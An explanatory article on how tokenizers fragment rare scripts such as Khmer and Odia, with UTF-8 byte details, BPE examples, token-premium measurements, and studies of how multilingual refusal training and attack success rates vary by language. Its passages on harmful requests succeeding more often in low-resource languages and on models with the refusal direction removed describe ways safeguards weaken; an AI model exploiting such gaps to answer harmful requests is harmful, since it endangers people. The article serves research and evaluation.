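# Token Fragmentation of Rare Scripts and Its Effect on Language Model Safety

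## How does a language model read text, and how does it learn to refuse?

Before a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, processes a text, a separate program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. These may be words, parts of words, single characters or single bytes. The tokenizer mostly keeps English words whole, but it tends to cut text in Khmer or Odia, two scripts that are scarce in the data developers usually use to build tokenizers, into much smaller pieces. Token fragmentation is the cutting of a text into many more tokens than the same content needs in a well-covered language such as English.

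Developers also train language models to refuse harmful requests, but this training is less effective in some languages than in others. Fragmentation may contribute to that weakness, or it may just occur in the same languages.

### From characters to vectors

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the standard for nearly all of the world's writing, assigns each character or mark a unique number, called a code point. Version 16.0 covers more than 150,000 characters in 168 scripts. A script is a writing system, and several languages may share one, as Hindi, Marathi and Nepali share Devanagari.

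Files hold bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, so an encoding must convert code points to bytes. Almost the entire web uses UTF-8. It uses one byte for each unaccented Latin letter, two for most other European letters and for Arabic and Hebrew, and three for most other characters in daily use, including those of Devanagari, Khmer, Odia and Chinese. Emoji and rare Chinese characters take four. The word "hello" is five code points and five bytes. The Hindi greeting नमस्ते (*namaste*) is eighteen bytes and six code points, four consonants and two marks that attach to them. This part of the gap between scripts exists before any tokenizer is involved and doesn't depend on how much Hindi text anyone has collected.

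The tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed list, its vocabulary, which gives each token a number. In the tokenizer that *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) examines, " the" with its leading space is token 262 and " at" is token 379. Some splits look arbitrary, such as the number 127 being one token and 677 being two. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Berglund and van der Merwe (2023) point out in *Formalizing BPE Tokenization* that this is enough to keep every word in "taking a ride on a boat" whole. The rarer words "aboard" and "vessel" split into "ab oard" and "ves sel".

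A token's number is only a label, so the model uses it to look up a row in a table. Each row is a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts to improve the model's predictions. The toy model in *Chapter 42*, a university course text on tokenizers, has 62 tokens, one for each of the 61 distinct characters in its Shakespeare corpus plus one special symbol. Each row has 96 numbers, so the whole table has 5,952. Large models have tens or hundreds of thousands of rows.

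The vectors then pass through a series of layers, and each layer computes new vectors by combining information from different positions in the text. These intermediate values are called activations, and researchers can record them to study what the model has extracted from a request. After the last layer, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. It uses these probabilities to write its answer one token at a time.

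### How a tokenizer gets its vocabulary

A vocabulary of whole words can't include every word people will use, though it would be simpler. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, addressed this problem in translation software, whose vocabularies were typically limited to 30,000 to 50,000 words even though German keeps forming new compounds. Single characters would cover every word, but they produce very long sequences, which take more computation and make the model carry information over longer distances. As a compromise between words and characters, they adapted byte-pair encoding (BPE), a compression method from 1994, to text.

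The procedure starts from single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring units inside words, merges the most frequent pair into a new unit, adds that unit to the vocabulary, and counts again. The developer decides in advance how many merges to make. The sample code that Sennrich and colleagues printed uses a corpus of four words: "low" (5 occurrences), "lower" (2), "newest" (6) and "widest" (3). Without the end-of-word symbol that they add, and with ties going to the pair that comes first, the first seven merges are these:

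| Merge | Pair | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low |
| 5 | n + e | 6 | ne |
| 6 | ne + w | 6 | new |
| 7 | new + est | 6 | newest |

At this point "low" and "newest" are one token each, "lower" is "low", "e", "r", and "widest" is "w", "i", "d", "est".

Suppose the corpus had also contained the Hindi greeting नमस्ते once. Each pair of neighbouring characters in it occurs once, while every pair in the English words occurs at least twice, so all the English pairs are merged first. Merges eight to ten complete "widest", and merges eleven and twelve complete "lower". The first merge inside the Hindi word would be the thirteenth. A developer who stops after ten merges gets a vocabulary in which the Hindi word takes six tokens and no English word in the corpus takes more than three.

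Real vocabularies involve tens of thousands of merges or more, but the rule is the same. Each merge joins the most common pair in the text the developer uses to build the tokenizer, so the scripts that make up most of that text get most of the merges, especially the early ones. The algorithm selects pairs only by how often they occur and has no rule that singles out Hindi.

The tokenizer splits new text into the starting units and then applies the merges in order of priority, which works even on words that were not in its training data. In another example from Sennrich and colleagues, merges learned from "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" turn the unseen word "lower" into "low" and "er". Few merges apply to an unseen word in a poorly covered script, so it stays in small units, and a character without its own token may be encoded as separate bytes (byte fallback). According to the documentation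 for Hugging Face's *Transformers*, a widely used software library, BPE is the library's most popular tokenization method, and Llama, Gemma and Qwen2 all use it.

Merges apply to strings of characters, regardless of language. Hausa and Swahili mostly use Latin letters, so text in either can reuse tokens that exist because of English or Spanish, even where those tokens fit its words badly. Khmer doesn't share its script with any language that has a large amount of text, so it has no similar source of tokens. The same tokenizer can therefore split one language into many more tokens than another, even when both have equally little text.

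Developers normally build the tokenizer first, freeze it, and only then train the model, because the model's table needs one row for each token. Many reuse an existing tokenizer instead of building one. In *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*, Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) object to both practices, arguing that inherited vocabularies often suit other data and other languages, and that frequency-based methods capture low-resource languages poorly. Their position paper reports no new experiments and offers its claims as hypotheses to test. Because the tokenizer is built before the model is trained, the two steps use separate bodies of text. A developer could train a model on a great deal of Odia with a tokenizer built from text containing almost none, though in practice a language that is scarce in one is usually scarce in the other.

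### How a model learns to refuse

Pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, only teaches a model to predict the next token in very large amounts of text. After pretraining, a model doesn't consistently refuse any kind of request. It learns to do so in safety training. A refusal is an answer, made of tokens like any other, in which the model declines to give what the user asked for, with or without a reason. In the simplest form of safety training, developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and train the model on these pairs until a refusal becomes the likely continuation of such a request.

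Preference training uses two answers to each request, a "chosen" one and a "rejected" one. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) used direct preference optimization, a method that makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one without a separate model to score answers. They built a dataset of more than 4,000 harmful requests in each of 12 European languages, covering 14 categories of crime and 10 styles of attack. In every pair, the chosen answer refuses the request and the rejected one complies.

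To see whether such training has worked, researchers give the model harmful requests and measure the attack success rate, the share it answers instead of refusing. Krasnodębska and colleagues count the share that get a harmful response, with two classifier models judging each response and a third settling disagreements. On their 1,400 test requests per language, the standard version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had a rate of 0.6% in English and 34.6% in Latvian. The rates were closer in the version with 70 billion parameters, at 3.3% in English and 5.6% in Latvian.

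All twelve languages use the Latin script, so a change of script cannot explain the gap, although Latvian may well need more tokens than English. The Latvian requests may also be harder to refuse than the English ones, because language models generated the requests separately in each language instead of translating them.

The attack success rate also has limits, because it counts outcomes without identifying their causes. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) criticizes existing multilingual benchmarks for treating safety as a yes-or-no matter of refusal, and points out that in languages a model handles poorly, grammatical failure often makes the results hard to interpret. If a model answers a request for a poison recipe with gibberish, the attack success rate goes down even though the model has not refused.

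Krasnodębska and colleagues tested whether safety training in English carries over to other languages. They started from copies of the two Llama models from which other developers had removed the refusal direction, a pattern in the activations that helps to cause refusal. They retrained these copies on different mixes of languages. After training on English data alone, the larger model had an average attack success rate of 9.1% in the six languages that they class as low-resource, compared with 0.8% after training on data in all twelve languages. They conclude that English is not enough, but this conclusion depends on the larger model, because English-only training did better in the smaller one (3.3% against 6.0%). English safety training clearly transfers to some extent, but it is less clear how much developers can rely on this, and the results cover only European languages in one script.

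### Which languages the safety data covers

For most languages, developers have had to rely on transfer. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi et al., 2024) reviews 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, dating from June 2018 to December 2024. Of these, 113 (78.5%) are only in English, 10 are only in Chinese, and Arabic, French, Hindi, Korean and Swedish have one each. The rest combine English with other languages. The dataset covering by far the most languages, 106, consists of machine translations from English. The review does not cover companies' private datasets, so it cannot show what data was used to train any particular commercial model.

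These datasets are mostly in English partly because of who makes them. US research institutions are among the most frequent contributors, led by Stanford University and the Allen Institute for AI. About half of the datasets are written by hand, mostly by the researchers themselves. Of the 59 datasets from 2024, 34 reuse older ones in whole or in part, which carries over the older datasets' English text. Research publications also favor English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found a growing gap between English and other languages, with even large languages such as Chinese getting very little attention.

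Safety datasets in languages other than English can contain less native-language material than they appear to. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited the Hausa, Swahili and French portions of 20 datasets. Some material that its makers described as the work of native speakers was machine-translated from English. One project used the same process for Hausa and Swahili, and its Swahili output comfortably passed the project's own threshold for translation quality, but its Hausa output fell below it. The audit found no native-language data on self-harm or sexual content in either Hausa or Swahili.

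Hausa is a low-resource language, which means that training data contains little Hausa text, regardless of how many people speak it. Companies rarely publish their training data, so studies use a proxy, most often a share below 0.1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Researchers apply the label inconsistently. Swahili falls below that threshold, but Onuoha and colleagues treat it as a middle case because more curated datasets exist for it. Krasnodębska and colleagues count Polish as low-resource, although the web has far more Polish than Swahili. The label also doesn't indicate which script a language uses or how many tokens a sentence takes.

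If a model answers a harmful request in Odia, the tokenizer may have split the request so badly that enough meaning survived to produce an answer but not enough to trigger a refusal. The splitting may also have been harmless, and the model was trained on too little Odia to identify what the request was about. Or the model may have interpreted the request correctly but answered because its safety training included nothing similar in Odia. A shortage of Odia text can cause all three problems at once, and an attack success rate for Odia doesn't show which of them is responsible.

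## What happens to a character that has no token of its own?

When a character is missing from the vocabulary, most tokenizers represent it as the bytes that store it in a file. For Khmer, this can mean three tokens for every letter and vowel sign, while an English letter takes one at most. The model's early layers must then combine these pieces into something like a word.

### How UTF-8 stores a character

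In UTF-8, the first bits of a character's first byte, called the lead byte, indicate the character's length. A byte that starts with 0 is a complete character. A lead byte that starts with 110 begins a two-byte character, 1110 a three-byte character and 11110 a four-byte character. The remaining bytes are continuation bytes, which start with 10. Software that starts reading in the middle of a file can therefore find the next character boundary, but a continuation byte alone doesn't identify a character.

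Programmers write a byte as two hexadecimal digits, which run from 0 to 9 and then from A to F, so the byte 255 is FF. The Khmer word for "Khmer", ខ្មែរ, begins with the letter ខ. Its code point is 1781 in hexadecimal and 0001 0111 1000 0001 in binary. UTF-8 divides these sixteen bits into groups of four, six and six and puts them after the prefixes 1110, 10 and 10. This gives 11100001 10011110 10000001, or E1 9E 81. The whole word has five code points and fifteen bytes:

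| Character | Function | Code point | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ខ | consonant | 1781 | E1 9E 81 |
| ◌្ | puts the next consonant underneath | 17D2 | E1 9F 92 |
| ម | consonant | 1798 | E1 9E 98 |
| ◌ែ | vowel sign | 17C2 | E1 9F 82 |
| រ | consonant | 179A | E1 9E 9A |

The English word "Khmer" has five code points too, but only five bytes.

Most of the extra bytes carry little information. Unicode puts Khmer in a block of 128 consecutive code points, so all its characters have the same lead byte, E1. That byte covers 4,096 code points and is also the lead byte for Burmese, Georgian and Mongolian letters. The second byte is 9E or 9F, depending on which half of the block the character is in. The third byte has 64 possible values and identifies the character within that half. In a text known to be Khmer, choosing among the 128 characters takes seven bits, of which the third byte supplies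 six, the second byte one and the lead byte none. Ten of the fifteen bytes in ខ្មែរ repeat E1 9E or E1 9F.

### Byte-level BPE and byte fallback

Byte-level BPE, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-2, starts from the 256 possible bytes instead of from characters. It then merges frequent pairs as before, even when a pair covers only part of a character. In ខ្មែរ, the pair E1 9E occurs three times, E1 9F twice and every other pair once, so a tokenizer whose training text includes some Khmer will probably merge those first two pairs early. The results are sub-character tokens, which hold only some of a character's bytes. They reduce the word from fifteen tokens to twelve and then to ten. Later merges add the third bytes, and the word takes five tokens once each of its five characters has its own.

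The other common design starts from whole characters and merges only those. If a character has no token of its own, the tokenizer uses byte fallback, which represents each byte as one token. A Khmer character therefore takes either one token or three.

| Khmer units in the vocabulary | Tokens for ខ្មែរ, byte-level BPE | Tokens for ខ្មែរ, byte fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Single bytes only | 15 | 15 |
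| E1 9E | 12 | impossible |
| E1 9E and E1 9F | 10 | impossible |
| The above and the sign ◌្ | 9 | 13 (with ◌្ only) |
| All five characters | 5 | 5 |

Byte-fallback and byte-level tokenizers have the same worst case, and the terms overlap in the literature. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) applies "byte-fallback" to a byte-level tokenizer that was trained on too little Devanagari to form merges and so uses three tokens for every character.

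*UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare et al., 2025) gives an example of a partly covered script. It uses cl100k_base, OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to split the opening of the *Rigveda*, अग्निमीळे (*agnim īḷe*, "I praise Agni"). The nine code points, which take 27 bytes, become twelve tokens. The first letter takes two tokens, E0 A4 and 85. Two other tokens each hold a complete sign and the first two bytes of the next letter, so that letter is split even though the token is longer than one character.

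According to Firestone and colleagues, OpenAI's models since GPT-2, Qwen up to Qwen3, and Llama 3 use byte-level BPE, while Llama 1 and 2, Mistral, and Gemma 1 to 3 use byte fallback. The researchers know of no experiment that compares the two designs with everything else held equal, presumably because it would require training several large models.

Some tokenizers have neither safeguard. *TokEval* (2026), a suite of tests for tokenizers, notes that byte fallback is off by default in Hugging Face's Tokenizers library. Even byte-level tokenizers can be incomplete. Three of TokEval's own, trained only on English text, lacked some bytes because the training program starts with only the bytes that occur in its sample. A tokenizer without the byte E1, which begins every Khmer character in UTF-8, cannot represent any Khmer. Other tokenizers delete characters without warning. *Vowel Signs Are Not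 Letters* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) reports that the tokenizer of NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta, loses 0.20% of the characters in Nepali test sentences.

### Cutting the text before any merge

Most byte-level tokenizers cut text into chunks and then apply merges separately within each chunk. The cutting step, called pre-tokenization, prevents a common phrase such as "the cat" from becoming one token. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) points out that the chunk boundaries therefore limit which tokens can form. The cuts follow a pattern that the developer writes by hand. *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025) remarks that developers adopted the earlier patterns without much empirical justification.

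GPT-2's pattern defines a word as a run of letters, with an optional space in front. Devanagari, Khmer and related scripts are abugidas, in which a consonant has a built-in vowel and a vowel sign replaces it with another. Unicode classifies these vowel signs as combining marks rather than letters, so each one ends the word under GPT-2's pattern. The Nepali word *nepālī*, which has three consonants and three vowel signs, splits into six chunks, and our Khmer word splits into five.

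GPT-4's pattern, which Llama 3 and Qwen3 share, lets a word start with one character that isn't a letter. This attaches each mark to the letters after it, so ខ្មែរ splits into three chunks: ខ, ្ម and ែរ. The vowel sign ែ belongs to the consonants before it but ends up with the one after it. The same rule produced the two tokens in the *Rigveda* example that combine a sign with part of the next letter. The newer patterns in GPT-4o, Llama 4 and Qwen3.5 keep marks with their letters, so the Khmer word remains a single chunk.

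Each chunk produces at least one token, so a text can never have fewer tokens than chunks. Regmi and colleagues use this to calculate the minimum fertility (the average number of tokens per word) without training a tokenizer. For Nepali sentences, the minimum is 4.67 tokens per word if only letters count as parts of words, and 1.14 if marks count too. They then trained two tokenizers that differed only in this rule, each with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, on text that was half Nepali. The letters-only tokenizer needed 4.78 tokens per word, and the one that included marks needed 1.58.

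They also varied the share of Nepali in the tokenizer's training text from 5% to 95%. Fertility changed by 1.7% under the letters-only rule and by 33.9% under the other rule. They had first blamed a shortage of Nepali text, but adding more had no effect. This is one of the few results that separate fragmentation from scarce data. With a letters-only rule, a language can have plenty of text and still take several tokens per word. The improvement from 4.78 to 1.58 is probably larger than most developers would see, because a tokenizer for a hundred languages wouldn't draw half of its training text from one of them.

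The rule doesn't affect ordinary text in Latin, Cyrillic, Korean or Chinese characters. It affected all 17 abugida languages that Regmi and colleagues tested. Compared with a rule that keeps marks with letters, it produced 4.14 times as many chunks for Odia and 5.11 times as many for Khmer. The Khmer figure is hard to interpret because Khmer doesn't put spaces between words, so the rule that keeps marks with letters would make a whole unspaced phrase one chunk. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) avoids such long chunks by cutting Khmer, Thai and similar text into pieces of at most six letters with their marks. The rule barely affects Arabic as people normally write it, without short vowels, but the same kind of text with its vowel marks restored splits into 6.5 times as many chunks.

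Adding vocabulary later doesn't help much. *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (Chaudhary, 2026) measured ten published extensions of Llama and Qwen tokenizers for six scripts with combining marks. All ten ended within 4% of the floor set by the original pre-tokenizer pattern. Changing the pattern has more effect. In *MUTANT* (2025), a paper on a tokenizer for Indian languages, Llama 4's pattern improved the number of tokens per word by 38 to 40% over GPT-2's.

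Even with a better pre-tokenization pattern, a tokenizer needs to have learned merges for the script. DeepSeek-V3's pattern keeps combining marks with their letters, but the model still uses 4.29 tokens per Nepali word, which Regmi and colleagues attribute to a lack of Devanagari in the tokenizer's training text. BPE can also split a syllable inside a chunk. No well-formed Devanagari syllable begins with a combining mark, but Chaudhary found that 55% of Llama 3's Nepali tokens and 26% of GPT-4o's do. *Type-Driven Tokenization for Brahmic Scripts* (2026) explains that this happens because a pre-tokenizer can require a break between tokens but can't forbid one.

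The old letters-only rule is still widely used. Regmi and colleagues found it in 63.3% of 1,345 popular text-generation models on Hugging Face, and the models with it accounted for 72.5% of downloads. That count includes models that people use only for English, where the rule does no harm.

### Tokens that hold part of a character

A model can learn a sub-character token's vector only from text in which that token occurs. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched the vocabularies of many open models for under-trained tokens, which occur rarely or never in training text. Such tokens can make a model produce garbled or invented output. Many tokenizers include single-byte tokens for the 13 byte values that never occur in valid UTF-8, so those tokens are never trained. Other tokens can be under-trained because BPE keeps both parts of every merge in the vocabulary, even if a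 fragment hardly ever appears by itself after being merged into a longer token. *LiteToken* (2026) calls these fragments "intermediate merge residues" and proposes removing them.

Land and Bartolo asked models to repeat individual tokens and confirmed that typically 0.1 to 1% of a vocabulary is severely under-trained. They left out tokens that encode only part of a character, because a prompt has to be valid text and part of a character isn't. Their evidence about those tokens comes only from the tokens' vectors.

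The main problem for Khmer may be that its tokens are ambiguous rather than rare. The token E1 9E occurs constantly in Khmer text, so a model trained on a fair amount of Khmer has seen it often. But it can begin any of 64 characters, and the byte 81 can end a Khmer letter, a Chinese character or an emoji, so neither means much without the tokens around it.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, tested how much this dependence matters. Each of the five vocabularies they examined had between 1,222 and 2,956 incomplete tokens, about 1% of its total. They paired some of these in combinations unlikely to occur in training and asked models to repeat the pairs. To rule out under-training as the cause of failures, they used only tokens from the better-trained half of each vocabulary and compared them with similarly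 trained complete tokens. Depending on the model, 33% to 77% of the unusual pairs were repeated incorrectly with all four prompts tested, compared with 0 to 20% of the pairs of complete tokens.

They then gave the models the same text with the cuts moved to character boundaries. Llama 3.1's failure rate dropped from 48% to 5%, and three of the other models also improved. The fifth, Cohere's Command R, got slightly worse (49% to 55%). Because only the cuts changed, the tokenizer's original cuts must have caused most of the failures in the four models that improved.

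This is good evidence that fragmentation can do harm by itself, but the test conditions were very artificial. The strings mixed scripts that almost never occur side by side. In an ordinary Khmer sentence, E1 9E is followed by the same bytes that followed it in training. Jang and colleagues also tested whether a model can repeat a phrase, which is much simpler than understanding or refusing a request.

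### When a model writes invalid text

The model generates text with the same tokens that encode its input, so it can also produce bytes that don't form characters. Firestone and colleagues prove that any vocabulary with at least one token that is not valid UTF-8 on its own can produce invalid output, because the output could consist of that token alone. The proof covers both byte fallback and byte-level BPE, since both include single-byte tokens such as E1 that are invalid by themselves. It shows only that invalid output is possible, and training may make it unlikely.

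Converting tokens to text in two parts and joining the parts can give a different result from converting all the tokens together. If a program converts the first five of the twelve *Rigveda* tokens and then the other seven, the letter न disappears because the break splits its bytes. Programs that display an answer while the model is still writing it have to wait until a character is complete before showing it, and several widely used ones initially didn't. SynCode, a tool that forces output to follow a given grammar, crashed in all 100 tests with emoji until Firestone and colleagues rewrote it to check bytes instead of characters.

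Models learn from examples to avoid invalid byte sequences, and this takes longer than learning to predict ordinary text. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Moon, Oba and colleagues (2026) trained a 355-million-parameter model on English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese, using byte fallback and a vocabulary of only 8,000 tokens. During training, they repeatedly gave it the first two bytes of a character and checked whether it continued with valid ones. The model's general prediction error improved rapidly until about 2.1 billion tokens of training, then more slowly, while its validity score didn't level off until about 4.2 billion.

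The model had partly learned a general rule and was partly imitating characters from its training text. Given two bytes, it scored 96.2% on characters that were common in training, 95.3% on rare ones and 87.0% on ones it had never seen. These scores give partial credit for characters that are still incomplete. The unseen characters were all four bytes long, and the training text had contained only one four-byte character, an emoji. Given only the first byte of an unseen character, the model completed that emoji in all 43 trials.

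Moon and colleagues also tested ten open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The share of outputs that were fully valid ranged from 0.9% for the smallest Gemma 3 to 89.8% for the larger Qwen3.5. The rates would be much higher in ordinary conversation, because the test starts in the middle of a character and counts output that ends partway through a character as a failure.

Producing the correct character was harder than producing a valid one. Given a sentence and the start of the missing character, Llama 2 completed the character correctly 33.1% of the time, while the larger Qwen3.5 did so 0.5% of the time. Moon and colleagues attribute Llama 2's higher score to its combination of byte fallback and a small vocabulary, which trains the model to spell characters in bytes. Vocabulary size probably matters more than the tokenizer's design. Gemma 3 has a large vocabulary and scored almost zero,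 although Firestone and colleagues classify its tokenizer as byte fallback. Moon and colleagues instead group it with GPT-2-style tokenizers.

None of these measurements include Khmer or an Indian script. Models learned to produce valid byte sequences reliably for Japanese before Korean and Chinese, partly because most of the Japanese test characters come from a narrow range with regular byte patterns. Khmer's range is also narrow, so a model may learn fairly early which bytes can follow E1 9E. But it needs training on enough Khmer text to choose the third byte that gives the right letter.

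## How many more tokens do some scripts need than others?

Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) found in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* that Odia text takes 1.4 times as many tokens as its English translation with the tokenizer of Sarvam-30B, a model built for Indian languages, and almost 13 times as many with that of Mistral-Nemo, a general-purpose model. A measurement of how badly a script fragments therefore applies only to a particular tokenizer. It also depends on what researchers divide the token count by, and they use at least four different measures.

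### Four measures, one sentence

"I drink water" is मैं पानी पीता हूँ in Hindi and ខ្ញុំផឹកទឹក in Khmer. Suppose a tokenizer has one token for each of the English words, one for each Devanagari character, and only the fragments E1 9E and E1 9F for Khmer, so that each Khmer character takes two tokens. Each space joins the token after it. The tokenizer is invented, but the counts follow exactly from these rules:

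| | English | Hindi | Khmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 3 | 14 | 22 |
| Words | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Characters (code points, including spaces) | 13 | 17 | 11 |
| Bytes in UTF-8 | 13 | 45 | 33 |
| Fertility = tokens ÷ words | 1.00 | 3.50 | 7.33 |
| Tokens per character = tokens ÷ characters | 0.23 | 0.82 | 2.00 |
| Tokens per byte = tokens ÷ bytes | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Token premium = tokens ÷ tokens in English | 1.00 | 4.67 | 7.33 |

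The Khmer fertility of 7.33 depends on counting the sentence as three words. The usual way to count words is to split at spaces, but Khmer, Lao, Burmese and Thai do not put spaces between words. By that count, the Khmer sentence is one word with a fertility of 22, and a longer phrase would score even higher with the same tokenizer. A word-segmentation program can find the boundaries, but the fertility then depends on the program. In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) rejected fertility as a measure partly because many of the languages they studied had no such program.

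Fertility isn't comparable across languages even when they put spaces between words. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, point out that linguists have no widely accepted definition of a word, and that a single word of Eastern Canadian Inuktitut can mean "They wanted to catch a walrus". A tokenizer that split this word into six tokens would have a fertility of 6. The English translation would also take six tokens if each word were kept whole, but the fertility would be 1. Fertility is most useful for comparing tokenizers on the same language.

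Tokens per character has the opposite problem with Chinese, where one character often expresses what takes several letters in English. Tokens per byte misleadingly makes Hindi look almost as efficient as English in the table (0.31 against 0.23), because UTF-8 uses three bytes for each Devanagari character.

The token premium avoids these problems by comparing translations of the same text. It also determines the price of a request and how much of the model's input limit the request uses. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023) introduced the measure in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*. Like that paper, most later measurements use FLORES-200, a set of about 2,000 sentences professionally translated into some 200 languages.

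The premium also has weaknesses. Two good translations of a sentence can differ in length, and Petrov and colleagues warn that FLORES contains many English-centric names and institutions, which may favor English. A tokenizer can also have a low premium because it needs many tokens for English. Sarvam-1, an earlier Sarvam model, has a premium of 1.07 for Marathi, but Arimbur and colleagues found that it needs 17% more tokens for English than GPT-4o does. Measured against GPT-4o's token count for English, its Marathi premium rises to 1.25. Short sentences like the one above are unreliable too. An everyday Marathi sentence about going to the market takes six tokens in GPT-4o's tokenizer, which generally needs 82% more tokens for Marathi than for English.

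### The measurements of 2023

Petrov and colleagues found that, in the tokenizer ChatGPT and GPT-4 used at the time, Portuguese came closest to English but still needed 1.48 times as many tokens for the same text. Hindi needed 4.79 times as many, Khmer 8.88, Lao 9.62 and Burmese 11.70. Shan, a language of Myanmar, needed the most, at 15.05 times as many. One Shan word for "you", written with a consonant and three marks, took nine tokens.

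Tokenizers designed for other languages also mostly favored English. In models built for French, German and Vietnamese, English had the lowest premium after the target language, ahead of close relatives such as Catalan for French or Dutch for German. Models that work directly on bytes didn't remove the gap, because Shan needs 3.94 times as many bytes as English. Indian scripts can still have low premiums. MuRIL, a model trained on 16 Indian languages and English, had a premium of 1.21 for Odia, compared with 12.48 for GPT-4's tokenizer.

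Ahia and colleagues studied 22 languages at about the same time and reported that those with a script of their own, such as Telugu and Georgian, took up to five times as many tokens as Latin-script languages. Petrov and colleagues give a higher figure for Georgian, 9.85, probably because they compare it with English alone, which takes far fewer tokens than most other Latin-script languages.

Ahia and colleagues also asked whether the fragmentation was caused by a shortage of data or by the script. OpenAI hadn't published its training data, so they ranked languages by their size in CC100, a large public web corpus. Low-resource languages in Latin script were less fragmented than better-resourced languages in other scripts. For BLOOMZ, an open model whose training corpus is public, the amount of data was a better predictor of fragmentation. They then chose one language per script and trained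 separate tokenizers for each on parallel text, with vocabularies of 5,000 to 50,000 tokens. The content and quantity of the training text were the same for every tokenizer, but the number of tokens per sentence still differed between scripts, even with the largest vocabularies.

### The gap in current models

The gap has narrowed in some newer tokenizers and persists in others. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) ran the tokenizer of Alibaba's open model Qwen3 on parallel text in 111 languages. Odia needed about ten times as many tokens as English, although the texts had similar numbers of characters. Hindi, which they class as high-resource, needed over four times as many, far more than many Latin-script languages with less data. Languages with less data tended to need more tokens, but script was the stronger predictor.

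A developer's list of supported languages is a poor guide to how much its tokenizer fragments each language. Qwen3 officially supports Odia and Burmese but not Māori or Amharic, yet its tokenizer fragments Odia and Burmese far more. Māori probably fragments less because it uses the Latin script, but Amharic has its own script, so script can't fully explain its lower fragmentation. Official support presumably reflects the text Alibaba trained the model on rather than the text used to build the tokenizer.

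Arimbur and colleagues compared nine tokenizers on 25 combinations of Indian languages and scripts. They work for a company with a tokenizer of its own, but they published their code and raw counts, and their figures for GPT-4's tokenizer agree almost exactly with those from 2023. Some of their premiums are these:

| Language and script | Qwen2.5 | Mistral-Nemo | GPT-4o | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
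| Hindi, Devanagari | 4.43 | 1.79 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Bengali, Bengali | 5.04 | 1.95 | 1.72 | 1.21 |
| Mizo, Latin | 1.94 | 1.87 | 1.81 | 1.78 |
| Kashmiri, Devanagari | 4.37 | 2.44 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| Kashmiri, Arabic | 3.45 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.33 |
| Odia, Odia | 9.73 | 12.93 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali, Ol Chiki | 8.93 | 12.45 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

Mizo has little text on the web, but like Hausa and Swahili it benefits from using the Latin script, and its premium stays below 2 in all four tokenizers. The premiums for Odia and Santali depend almost entirely on whether the developer included tokens for their scripts in the vocabulary.

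Kashmiri allows a cleaner comparison because the language and content stay the same while the script changes. Sarvam-1 has a premium of 1.74 for Kashmiri in Devanagari and 7.25 in Arabic script. Its premium is similarly high for Urdu (7.41), which also uses Arabic script, though several other tokenizers have low premiums for Urdu. This is strong evidence that the script, and what a particular tokenizer has learned about it, can change the token count severalfold.

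Older tokenizers also use fewer tokens for South Asian languages when they are written in Latin letters. Arimbur and colleagues tested this with about 10,000 Wikipedia strings in each of 12 South Asian languages, which native speakers had romanized by hand. GPT-4's tokenizer used only 25 to 53% as many tokens for the romanized versions as for the originals. GPT-4o's tokenizer, which has far more tokens for these scripts, used about the same number for both versions in most of the languages.

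### Cyrillic and Greek

Among European languages, text in a non-Latin script doesn't always need more tokens than text in Latin script. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) measured fertility, the number of tokens per word, on parallel text and averaged it over six tokenizers. All the languages put spaces between words, so the measure is well defined. English averaged 1.23 tokens per word. Bulgarian, which uses Cyrillic, averaged 2.33, almost the same as the related languages Croatian (2.31) and Czech (2.28), which use Latin script. Maltese, which also uses Latin script, had the highest average, 3.10.

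Ukrainian, also written in Cyrillic, had 2.66 tokens per word. Ovcharov attributes the difference from Polish (2.25) mainly to data, since three large web corpora contain between 2.4 and 5.7 times as much Polish as Ukrainian. He may well be right, but his corpus figures leave out Bulgarian, so they can't explain why Ukrainian is more fragmented than Bulgarian, which is also a Slavic language in Cyrillic. He also concludes that the same content takes 2.2 times as many tokens in Ukrainian as in English, which assumes that words in both languages carry equal content. Ukrainian has no articles and usually needs fewer words, so the real ratio is probably lower.

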